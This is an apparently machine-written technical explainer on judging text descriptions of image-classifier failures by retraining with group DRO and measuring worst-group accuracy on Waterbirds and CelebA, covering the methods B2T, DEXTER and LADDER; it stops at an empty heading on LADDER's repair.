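# Judging Written Descriptions of Image-Classifier Failures by the Accuracy of a Retrained Model

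## Classifier failures, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers make one by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its answers match the labels on a large collection of training images. A classifier can be right almost all the time and still fail regularly on one kind of picture. A failure description is a word, phrase or sentence that names such a kind, for example "waterbirds photographed in a forest". Researchers have developed several methods that find these failures and describe them in words. A common way to score the descriptions is to use them to retrain the classifier, then measure the new classifier's accuracy on the kind of image where classifiers of this sort do worst.

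### High average accuracy and a failing group

Waterbirds, a common benchmark in this research, contains pictures of two classes of birds, waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so a network can get most answers right from the background alone. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, cite a typical result from an earlier paper, in which a classifier with ordinary training averages 97.3% accuracy but reaches only 62.6% on the group of images where it does worst.

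The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a class and an incidental attribute that holds in the training data but does not define the class. A mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. Bias-aligned images follow the correlation (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and bias-conflicting images break it (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water). A group is an annotated subset of a benchmark whose images share a class and one further attribute, here the background, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on the test images of group $g$, and $p_g$ is the weight of that group in the average, then

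$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g .$$

The size of a group affects the first number through its weight and has no such effect on the second.

In ordinary training, size counts for a great deal. The technical name for this kind of training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training images,

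$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the network's answer departs from the label. Waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms in this sum, about 1.2%. A rule that gets most of them wrong can still have a low average loss.

That is only part of the explanation, because a large network usually has enough capacity to fit the exceptions as well. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. The network had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked reliably on others of the same kind. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights, so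 that the network could no longer fit every image, and ordinary training fitted the other groups at the expense of the worst one. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Nearly all the evidence on the retraining test comes from two benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues made the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which includes species labels and a traced outline of each bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a set of photographs of scenes, and show either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other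 species counts as a landbird. The 95-to-5 division applies only to the training images. In the test images, and in the validation images used to choose training settings, each class appears equally often on land and on water.

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The classifier must tell blond hair from any other colour, and the incidental attribute is whether the person is annotated as male or female. The correlation between the two was not introduced deliberately; 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training images are blond, according to *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021). People with other hair colours include similar numbers of men and women, so the bias-conflicting images of most interest are those of blond men. Ordinary training does even worse here than on Waterbirds,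 with 94.9% average accuracy and 47.7% worst-group accuracy according to Kim and colleagues.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the size of every group in each part of the data. Its training counts match the totals and smallest-group sizes that Sagawa and colleagues report. The last column shows each group's share of the training images.

| Benchmark | Group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of training |
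|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 41.1% |
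| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 0.9% |

The bias-conflicting groups of Waterbirds make up 5% of the training images but half of the test images, so the term "minority groups", which *Just Train Twice* (2021) and many other papers use for them, fits only the training images. Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training images, which gives waterbirds on land a weight of 0.012. An error rate of 37.4% on that group therefore lowers the average by only 0.4 points. If every test image had equal weight, the same error rate would lower the average by about 4 points, and the average could not exceed 96%. The reported average of 97.3% is therefore the accuracy to expect when 95% of the birds appear on their usual background, as in the training images.

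A practitioner would rarely have such an even validation set. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that people normally validate on a random part of their training data, which would be just as skewed and would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. They could balance Waterbirds because they made the pictures themselves, but for CelebA they had to use the blond men already in the dataset.

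The worst group in CelebA has only 180 test images, so one percentage point of accuracy on that group is about two photographs. After a search over training settings, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for ordinary training of 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. The standard deviations are 3.7 and 1.9 points, calculated with a binomial formula that accounts only for the number of test images. At an accuracy of 90%, the formula gives about 2.2 points for the 180 CelebA images and 1.2 points for the 642 images in the Waterbirds group. A one-point difference between two methods on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one of them is better.

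The accuracy reported for ordinary training also varies from paper to paper. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 73.2% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds over three runs, more than ten points above the 62.6% in the opening example. The average accuracy it reports is lower than in that example, at 90.8%. A method's apparent gain over ordinary training therefore depends partly on which paper's baseline is used.

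### Slices, CLIP and kinds of access

Benchmarks of this kind come with group labels, but most collections of images have none, or have labels for attributes that turn out to be harmless. A slice is a subset of images that a method has found without group labels and on which the classifier does worse than elsewhere. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches for slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) defines such a method as one that takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images and returns some number of subsets of those images. Each subset should match a group that a person would recognise as one kind of thing, and the classifier's accuracy on it should be lower than on the whole set. Some methods also describe each subset in words, while others return only the images and leave the naming to a person.

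Most of the work connects words with images using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a picture fits a phrase, so a program can rank thousands of photographs by their similarity to "a photo of a bird in the forest" without any annotation of backgrounds. The quality of the ranking depends on the model, and Kim and colleagues warn that gaps in the training data of such models may limit how well they match images to text. They also warn that captioning models may do poorly on medical or satellite images.

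Methods also differ in the access they require. A black-box method uses only the classifier's outputs, which are all a customer gets from a commercial classifier behind an online interface. A white-box method also uses the weights, gradients or internal features. Either kind can be data-free, meaning that it finds its description without the classifier's training or test images. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether they use the weights, the data and the true group labels, and call a method "grey-box" if it needs the weights but no data.

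Luo and colleagues distinguish methods that use true group labels in training, methods that use them only on validation images to choose settings, and methods that use them for neither. The term "data-free" applies only to the search for the description. Retraining the classifier still requires the training images, and computing worst-group accuracy requires the true group labels of the test images.

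### Why failure descriptions are useful and hard to score

If a slice has no written description, someone still has to work out what its images have in common. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company testing an object detector for a self-driving car. The company cannot decide what to do from just a folder of dash-cam photographs in which the detector missed a stop sign. If an engineer can say that the detector misses stop signs in snow, the company can collect more pictures in snowy regions or delay the new detector's release there. People outside the company can use such a description too. Johnson and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial face-recognition systems were less accurate on women with darker skin, which influenced how researchers assemble face data and the public debate about regulating these systems.

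People can also check a description. Anyone who doubts the sentence about snow can collect new pictures of stop signs in snow and count the errors. Kim and colleagues add that retraining methods can use a short name for a group. They leave the final judgement about a proposed bias to people.

If the description is wrong and the detector does just as well in snow, the company has wasted its effort. Johnson and colleagues note that the attempted repair may even lower accuracy on other groups.

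It is hard to tell a good failure description from a bad one by its wording. A language model can write a fluent sentence about almost any set of pictures, and Carnemolla and colleagues concede that a description may sound plausible without matching anything the classifier uses. A description can also be accurate but useless. For example, "a photograph of a bird" fits every image in Waterbirds, whether the classifier labels it correctly or not. A failure description is right only if the classifier's accuracy is clearly lower on the images that fit it than on the class as a whole.

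Checking this directly takes labour, since somebody has to go through the stop signs and mark the ones in snow. It also shows only whether one proposed failure is real, not whether the method has missed a worse one. As Johnson and colleagues observe, practitioners working with real data often lack the full set of groups on which a classifier underperforms, and a comparison with known groups can only credit a method for failures that somebody has already annotated. Waterbirds and CelebA each have a single known bias against which a method can be checked.

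The retraining test uses the words of a description to sort the training images into pseudo-groups, which are group labels that a method infers. It then retrains a classifier with group DRO, a form of training that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The score is the new classifier's worst-group accuracy on the annotated test images, which Carnemolla and colleagues treat as a measure of the description's quality.

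## How a description is turned into a worst-group score

Several later papers run the retraining test with a procedure that Kim and colleagues devised for their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T). B2T takes its words from captions of the images a classifier gets wrong, but the remaining steps would work with words from any source.

### From words to pseudo-groups

Group DRO needs a group number for every training image, and B2T gets these numbers from CLIP. A program puts each word into a set of prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". Each prompt combines a general phrase from a list published with CLIP, a phrase written for the benchmark, and the word itself. Kim and colleagues used these words and phrases:

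| Benchmark | Attribute value | Words | Phrases written for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Male | man, male | the word alone; "[word] celebrity" |
| CelebA | Non-male | an empty string | the same |
| Waterbirds | Land background | forest, woods, tree, branch | the word alone; "bird on [word]", "bird on a [word]", "bird and a [word]"; the same three with "fowl" |
| Waterbirds | Water background | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake | the same |

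Kim and colleagues pool the prompts for each attribute value into an ensemble, which in ordinary CLIP practice means averaging their vectors. If $t_a$ is the pooled vector for attribute value $a$, and $f(x)$ is the vector of image $x$, then the inferred attribute and the pseudo-group are

$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_{a} \, \cos\big(f(x), t_a\big), \qquad \hat g(x) = \big(y, \hat a(x)\big).$$

The class label $y$ comes with the training data, so only the other half of the group label comes from the description. Suppose a picture labelled "waterbird" has a similarity of 0.24 to the land prompts and 0.21 to the water prompts. It goes into the pseudo-group of waterbirds on land, whatever its real background. Another waterbird picture with similarities of 0.221 and 0.220 goes into the same pseudo-group, because the rule depends only on which similarity is higher.

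B2T uses no word for women in the CelebA row. The empty string there leaves prompts such as "a photo of a celebrity", and a face counts as male if it lies closer to the prompts with "man" or "male" than to these prompts.

### Choices that need knowledge of the benchmark

B2T scores each candidate word by how much more closely it matches the misclassified images of a class than the correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues say that they select words scoring above 1.0, but that threshold alone does not produce the lists in the table. The land words include "forest" (2.27) and "woods" (2.24) but omit the top two entries for the waterbird class, "bamboo forest" (3.61) and "bamboo" (2.85). The water words omit the top entry for landbirds, "seagull" (3.10). This omission is sensible because a seagull is a bird and not a place, but only someone who already suspects the background would see that.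 The water words also include "ocean" and "boat", which B2T's default captioning model did not find in the paper's comparison of captioning models, although other models did.

Someone also has to decide which words to merge. If each of the eleven Waterbirds words had its own attribute value, the two classes would yield 22 pseudo-groups. Kim and colleagues merge the words into "land" and "water", which gives exactly the four groups that the benchmark's makers annotated. But "surfer" could equally well suggest a failure on pictures with people in them, and an unfamiliar set of images would have no annotations for checking which reading was right.

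In their appendix, Kim and colleagues argue that this step does not require human oversight, because high-scoring words identify minority groups by themselves. They still recommend that people monitor the result, since bias is partly a matter of judgement. Their argument covers which words matter, but not how a program would know that "dock" and "lake" name the same attribute value.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a data-free method that looks for words describing what a classifier associates with each class. For Waterbirds it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. The researchers average the CLIP vectors of each class's four words. An image counts as bias-aligned if it is closer to its own class's average and bias-conflicting if it is closer to the other class's, so nobody has to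 sort the words into land and water. For CelebA, however, they left the non-blond side blank, as in B2T, and used "woman", "person", "head" and "girl" for the blond side.

The pseudo-groups do not match the true groups exactly, so some images enter the retraining with the wrong group number. Carnemolla and colleagues measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The pseudo-groups made from DEXTER's words scored 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other, and those made from B2T's words scored 0.99 and 0.75.

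### Group DRO

Group DRO receives the images, their class labels and their group numbers. It does not receive the words. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ training images, let

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

be the average loss on that group. Group DRO looks for the network weights that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

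Because each sum is divided by $n_g$, a group of 56 images counts as much as a group of 3,498. To train a network with this objective, Sagawa and colleagues rewrite it with a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights are never negative and sum to one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two problems are the same because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and equals that term when all the weight is on it. Training alternates between updating $q$ and $\theta$. With images in batches, one round goes as follows.

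1. The program draws a batch in which every group is equally likely to appear.
2. It computes the average loss of each group in the batch.
3. It multiplies each group weight by the exponential of the step size times that group's loss, and divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

4. It adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

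Suppose that the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and that the network does badly on waterbirds on land. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, chosen here to make the change visible, one update gives:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.250 |
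| Waterbird on land | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.830 | 0.455 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.151 |

Waterbirds on land now have about 45% of the weight and account for 76% of the weighted loss. Ordinary training would weight the same four losses by the number of images in each group, and waterbirds on land would account for about 15% of the total. The weight of landbirds on water hardly changes, although their loss is above the plain average of the four, because the very high loss of waterbirds on land makes up so much of the total.

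In practice the step size is much smaller. The sample commands that Sagawa and colleagues published with their code use the program's default of 0.01. With that step size, the update in the table would raise the weight of waterbirds on land only from 0.250 to 0.252. But if the losses stayed the same, 100 such updates would give the weights in the last column, and with batches of 128 images that takes fewer than three passes through Waterbirds. The weights therefore reflect a group's losses over many batches, so a few unusually hard pictures do not redirect the training.

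An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they introduced the gradual update. They prove that the gradual version converges when the loss is a convex function of the network weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the evidence that the method works for image classifiers comes from experiments. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

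A simpler method would give small groups a fixed extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by drawing images from each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Fixed weights equalise the influence of the groups, but one group may be harder to learn than another of the same size. They also construct a small example with a non-convex loss in which no fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution.

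### Regularisation and group size

The objective has little effect on a network that can fit every training image. Once all the losses are close to zero, changing the group weights gives the network almost nothing new to learn. Rare groups make this worse. If a quarter of the images drawn in one pass through Waterbirds come from the 56 waterbirds on land, each of those images appears about 21 times, and the network can memorise it.

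Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. They tried a strong penalty on large weights and, separately, stopping training after a single pass through the data. All the results below are worst-group test accuracies in per cent, obtained with oracle groups, the true group labels that come with the benchmark.

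| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard settings, many passes | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Even with the true group labels, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA under standard settings. With a strong penalty, it gained 49 points over ordinary training. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, because it made ordinary training worse on both benchmarks. A network that cannot fit all the training data loses accuracy on some groups, and the training objective determines which ones.

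Even a strongly regularised network does not generalise equally well on every group. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The researcher chooses the constant $C$, and $C = 2$ worked best on the Waterbirds validation images. At that value, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, so the smaller group receives more weight than its training loss alone would give it. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. At $C = 4$ on Waterbirds it overcorrected,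 and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

In the retraining test, $n_g$ is the number of images that CLIP assigned to the pseudo-group. If CLIP put 200 pictures among the waterbirds on land instead of 56, the same constant would add only 0.14 to their loss. Labelling errors can therefore change the training both by mixing different kinds of picture in one group and by altering the correction for the group's size.

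### Choosing the settings and the epoch

Each run of group DRO produces a network after every epoch, or pass through the training images, and different settings produce different networks. The researchers have to choose one network to test.

Kim and colleagues start with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that has already learned from the large photograph collection ImageNet. For Waterbirds they train it for 300 epochs in batches of 128. Their search covers eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), penalty on large weights, and the constant $C$:

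| Learning rate | Penalty | Values of $C$ | Number of settings |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1.0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |

They choose the setting and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images, and report the test accuracy of that network. Eight settings with 300 epochs each give 2,400 candidate networks. For CelebA they give only one setting, which uses a learning rate of 0.00001, a penalty of 0.1, no group-size adjustment, and 50 epochs of training in batches of 64. That setting is not among the eight, so the search appears to apply only to Waterbirds.

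Computing worst-group accuracy on validation images requires group labels for those images. Kim and colleagues do not state whether they used the true labels or labels inferred from their words. They say they follow the training protocol of Sagawa and colleagues, who used true groups for validation, and they describe applying CLIP labelling to a "training sample". Both details suggest that they used true labels for validation, but neither confirms it. Their table comparing B2T with other methods does not resolve the question, because its column for ground-truth labels covers only labels used in training.

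If the validation groups were the true ones, B2T used no group labels to train its networks but did use them to choose which network to keep. Those labels would cover 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA. Anyone repeating the procedure on a new dataset would have to annotate the attribute that the description was supposed to reveal. *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024) treats this kind of labelling as the main obstacle. It compares its own approach, which can infer groups with the help of generated images, with leading methods that require people to label tens of thousands of images.

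Using inferred validation groups would support the stronger claim that B2T needs no group labels before the final test. But a poor description could then put training images in the wrong groups and also lead to the wrong choice of epoch. A network might do well on every pseudo-group in the validation set and still fail on the true group of waterbirds on land.

The settings also reflect some knowledge of the true groups. The eight Waterbirds combinations are the ones Sagawa and colleagues searched, and the CelebA setting matches their strong-penalty run. They arrived at these values while measuring accuracy on the annotated groups. Someone working with a new dataset would not know to try a penalty of 1.0, which is ten thousand times the usual value.

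Selection by true groups cannot produce a high score on its own. Sagawa and colleagues selected their ordinary ERM networks this way, and worst-group accuracy stayed below 65% on both benchmarks. But selection has a large effect once training uses informative groups. On CelebA, group DRO with the same oracle groups scored 41.1% at standard settings and 88.9% after the search.

### What the score measures

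The final number depends on the description and on everything done with it afterwards:

$$\text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\text{prompts, CLIP}}\; \text{pseudo-groups} \;\xrightarrow{\text{group DRO}}\; \text{networks} \;\xrightarrow{\text{validation}}\; \text{one network} \;\xrightarrow{\text{test}}\; \min_g A_g .$$

A low score may mean that the description is wrong. It may also mean that CLIP matched the words badly, that the regularisation was too weak, or that the validation images led to the choice of the wrong epoch. The steps after grouping can change the score a lot. In the CelebA runs with oracle groups, the group labels were always correct, yet the scores differed by almost 48 points. Two descriptions can therefore be compared by their scores only if both were tested with the same prompts, CLIP model, training settings and selection rule.

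Kim and colleagues train a new classifier from ImageNet-pretrained weights rather than repairing the original, whose mistakes were used to find the words. The score therefore measures whether the words help train a better classifier on the same data, but it does not directly test whether they explain the original's mistakes.

The description affects the new network only through how it divides the training images. Two descriptions that divide them identically must receive the same score, apart from random variation between training runs, even if one is much clearer or more accurate. The score also does not depend on which side of the division a description names. B2T's words for the waterbird class, such as "forest", name the background on which the classifier fails, while DEXTER's, such as "sea", name the background it relies on, but both sets of words separate land from water. Group DRO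 finds the group with the highest loss by itself, so a description that named the wrong background as the cause of the failures could score as well as one that named the right background.

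## Descriptions written from a classifier's mistakes

B2T and a later method, LADDER, both start from images that a trained classifier got wrong. The images need class labels so that mistakes can be identified, and they should be images the classifier did not train on. Neither method needs group labels to find its words. B2T needs only the classifier's answers, while LADDER also needs the classifier's internal features.

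### Keywords from captions

Kim and colleagues take one class at a time. A captioning model writes a short sentence about each validation image of that class that the classifier got wrong. The YAKE algorithm then extracts up to 20 keywords, of at most three words each, from the captions. There may not be many captions. For example, the paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 89.9% for landbirds, which leaves 94 mistakes among the 933 validation landbirds.

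Many of the keywords are useless. The default captioning model, ClipCap, learned from captions in which general terms replace specific names, so its keywords for birds include "species" and "biological species". B2T filters them with the CLIP score, which is the keyword's average similarity to the misclassified images of the class minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. If $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for image $x$ and $t_a$ its vector for keyword $a$, the score is

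$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \cos\big(f(x), t_a\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \cos\big(f(x), t_a\big).$$

The difference between two average cosines cannot exceed 2, but some published scores do, so Kim and colleagues evidently multiply the difference by a constant, probably 100.

| Class | Keywords and CLIP scores |
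|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, bamboo 2.85, forest 2.27, woods 2.24, bird −0.09, pond −0.27 |
| Landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |
| Blond | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |

"Bird" scores close to zero because it fits misclassified and correctly classified waterbirds about equally well. "Actress" has a strongly negative score because it fits the blond people the classifier labels correctly.

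The score depends on both how common an attribute is and how badly the classifier does on images that have it. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the misclassified images and a fraction $r$ of the correctly classified ones have the attribute, and that having it raises an image's similarity to the keyword by $\delta$. The score is then $(q - r)\,\delta$. For example, suppose a classifier is right on 60% of 133 waterbirds on land and 95% of 133 on water. It makes about 60 mistakes, 53 of them on land, so $q$ is 0.88 and $r$ is 0.39. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the factor of 100, a word for land scores 2.5. If ten of the 60 mistakes also shared a rare attribute on which the classifier was always wrong, the word for that attribute would score only 0.8, below the paper's threshold of 1.0.

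In the appendix's CelebA results, the classifier is right on 27.8% of the blond people associated with "player" and 38.2% of those associated with "man". But "player" scores 0.42 and "man" scores 1.22, so only "man" passes.

The formula does not include the number of mistakes, so the score of "forest" can stay high when a classifier makes far fewer mistakes, if the remaining ones still happen mostly in forests. Kim and colleagues also ran B2T on a classifier trained with group DRO. "Man" disappeared from the CelebA keywords, and the score of "seagull" fell from 3.10 to 1.85, but "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97.

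### Does the CLIP score track accuracy?

Across the keywords for waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the CLIP score and what they call subgroup accuracy. This is the area under an ROC curve, not a percentage of correct answers. They compute it for each keyword by varying a threshold on the images' similarity to that keyword. The area appears to be the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image fits the keyword better than a randomly chosen misclassified one. It is 0.29 for "bamboo" and about 0.5 for "bird".

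On this reading, the two quantities are bound to agree because both compare the same CLIP similarities across the same two sets of images, one using averages and the other ranks. They would agree even if CLIP matched a keyword to the wrong images.

The appendix also gives a plain accuracy for each keyword, apparently over the images whose captions contain it, which allows a more independent check. The correlation between score and accuracy works out at −0.57 across the 20 landbird keywords. Across the 20 waterbird keywords it is −0.06, largely because "area" and "great bird" have negative scores and an accuracy of 0%. Without those two it is −0.40. Such keywords may cover only one or two pictures, so noise in the accuracies could account for much of the difference. Even so, the evidence that a higher score means a worse failure is much weaker than −0.95 suggests.

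The same appendix explains the words that B2T used to sort the training images. Its scores differ slightly from those in the main text ("forest" has 2.12 instead of 2.27), and its lists contain neither "bamboo" nor "seagull". The waterbird keywords above 1.0 in these lists are "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", which are the four land words in the labelling prompts. Eight landbird keywords exceed 1.0. Seven of them are the water words in the prompts, and the eighth, "rocks" (1.02), was left out.

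So the threshold accounts for nearly all the Waterbirds words, although the scores in the main text appear inconsistent with this. No one had to sort the words into land and water by meaning, because every land word came from misclassified waterbirds and every water word from misclassified landbirds. This works for two classes with one bias that runs in opposite directions. With ten classes, or two biases in the same class, someone would have to decide which words belong together.

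### Other captioning and scoring models

Kim and colleagues tested how much the keywords depend on ClipCap by trying four other captioning models, BLIP, CoCa, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. All five models led to "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but they differed on finer terms. For example, only ClipCap led to "rainforest" and "lake". Kim and colleagues compared only the keywords and did not retrain a classifier for each captioning model, but the shared keywords are enough to separate land from water and men from women.

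The scores depend more on the scoring model than the paper's summary of "consistent rankings" suggests. "Man" scores 1.06 with CLIP and 4.04 with BLIP-2, and the other words' scores also change. With BLIP-2, "player" (2.67) and even "face" (1.46) would pass a threshold of 1.0. Anyone who changed the scoring model would need a new threshold, and with unfamiliar data they would have no known bias to calibrate it against.

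Kim and colleagues also applied B2T to data without annotated biases, such as Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. For wardrobes, the top keyword was "cave", with a score of 1.83 and an accuracy of 0%. Wardrobes in low-income homes often stand in dark rooms, and the captioning model described one such room as a cave. The keyword describes the picture incorrectly, but it still led the researchers to a real kind of failure.

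Other keywords exposed errors in the labels. In ImageNet, "bee" was a keyword for images labelled "fly" because some of those images showed bees. The classifier was correct about those images, and retraining it on groups made from this keyword would reinforce the wrong labels.

### Hypotheses from internal features

A keyword can name a thing or a place, but it describes a relation between two things poorly. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) built a small dataset to show this. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs, with the yellow box on the left in 95% of one class's training images and the boxes placed at random in the other class. A classifier trained on these images did poorly on test images without this pattern. The first explanation from their method, LADDER, was that the classifier relied on the "relative positioning of red and yellow box". LADDER could find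 this relation only because the captions, written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose language and vision model, mentioned where the boxes were.

The name stands for Language-Driven Discovery and Error Rectification. For each class, the discovery stage has five steps.

1. The program fits a linear map $\pi$ from the classifier's internal features $\Phi(x)$ to CLIP's image vectors $f(x)$, by minimising the average squared distance over the training images:

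$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert W^{\top}\Phi(x_i) + b - f(x_i) \big\rVert^2 .$$

2. It averages the mapped features of the correctly classified validation images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{correct}} \pi(\Phi(x)) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}} \pi(\Phi(x)).$$

3. It retrieves the sentences whose CLIP text vectors have the largest dot product with $\Delta$, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. The sentences may be captions or radiology reports, and they need not belong to the images in question.
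4. A language model reads these sentences and proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend. It also writes five test sentences for each attribute.
5. The program averages the vectors of the test sentences and takes the dot product with each image's mapped features. This gives a similarity $s_H(x)$ for each hypothesis $H$. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form a slice if their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

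When image and text vectors have length one, B2T's score for a keyword is the dot product of the keyword's vector with the average vector of the misclassified images minus that of the correctly classified images. LADDER uses the classifier's own image features instead of CLIP's and subtracts in the opposite order, so its hypotheses describe what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack. For waterbirds, it proposed "water bodies like oceans and lakes", which corresponds to the failure description "waterbirds without water".

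The language model, GPT-4o, receives the retrieved sentences but no images. Ghosh and colleagues left the dataset names and words such as "water", "gender" and "tube" out of its instructions. This prevents obvious hints, although GPT-4o's training data probably include papers about Waterbirds and CelebA. Its hypotheses for landbirds were a bamboo forest, yellow colour, perching on a branch, flight, and perching on top of a tree. Yellow may be a characteristic of some landbirds, so lower accuracy on landbirds without it would be a failure, but not necessarily one caused by a spurious correlation.

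The fifth step finds some very large gaps, such as 97.3% accuracy on waterbirds that appear to be flying and 68.6% on the rest. The Waterbirds dataset doesn't annotate pose, so LADDER gets no direct credit for this finding in worst-group accuracy, whether or not the finding is right.

An even larger gap appears in the NIH collection of chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of about 98% on pneumothorax patients with a tube and 31% on those without one. They used LADDER's similarities to determine which patients had a tube. But in their table of repair results, an ordinarily trained classifier of the same type has an accuracy of 60.3% on patients without tubes.

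The way LADDER sorts images probably accounts for much of this difference. It uses the same features to detect a tube that the classifier uses to make its prediction. If a tube is present but those features don't capture it, the image is more likely both to be misclassified and to be placed in the "no tube" slice. So LADDER may find the right attribute but exaggerate the size of the failure. An annotator who looked at the X-rays would give a less biased estimate.

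LADDER is not a black-box method, because its discovery stage needs the feature vector of every image and its repair replaces the classifier's last layer. A comparison that lists LADDER as needing no weights is misleading. Although the discovery stage could run on exported features without the weights, a customer who receives only predictions could run B2T but not LADDER.

### LADDER's repair

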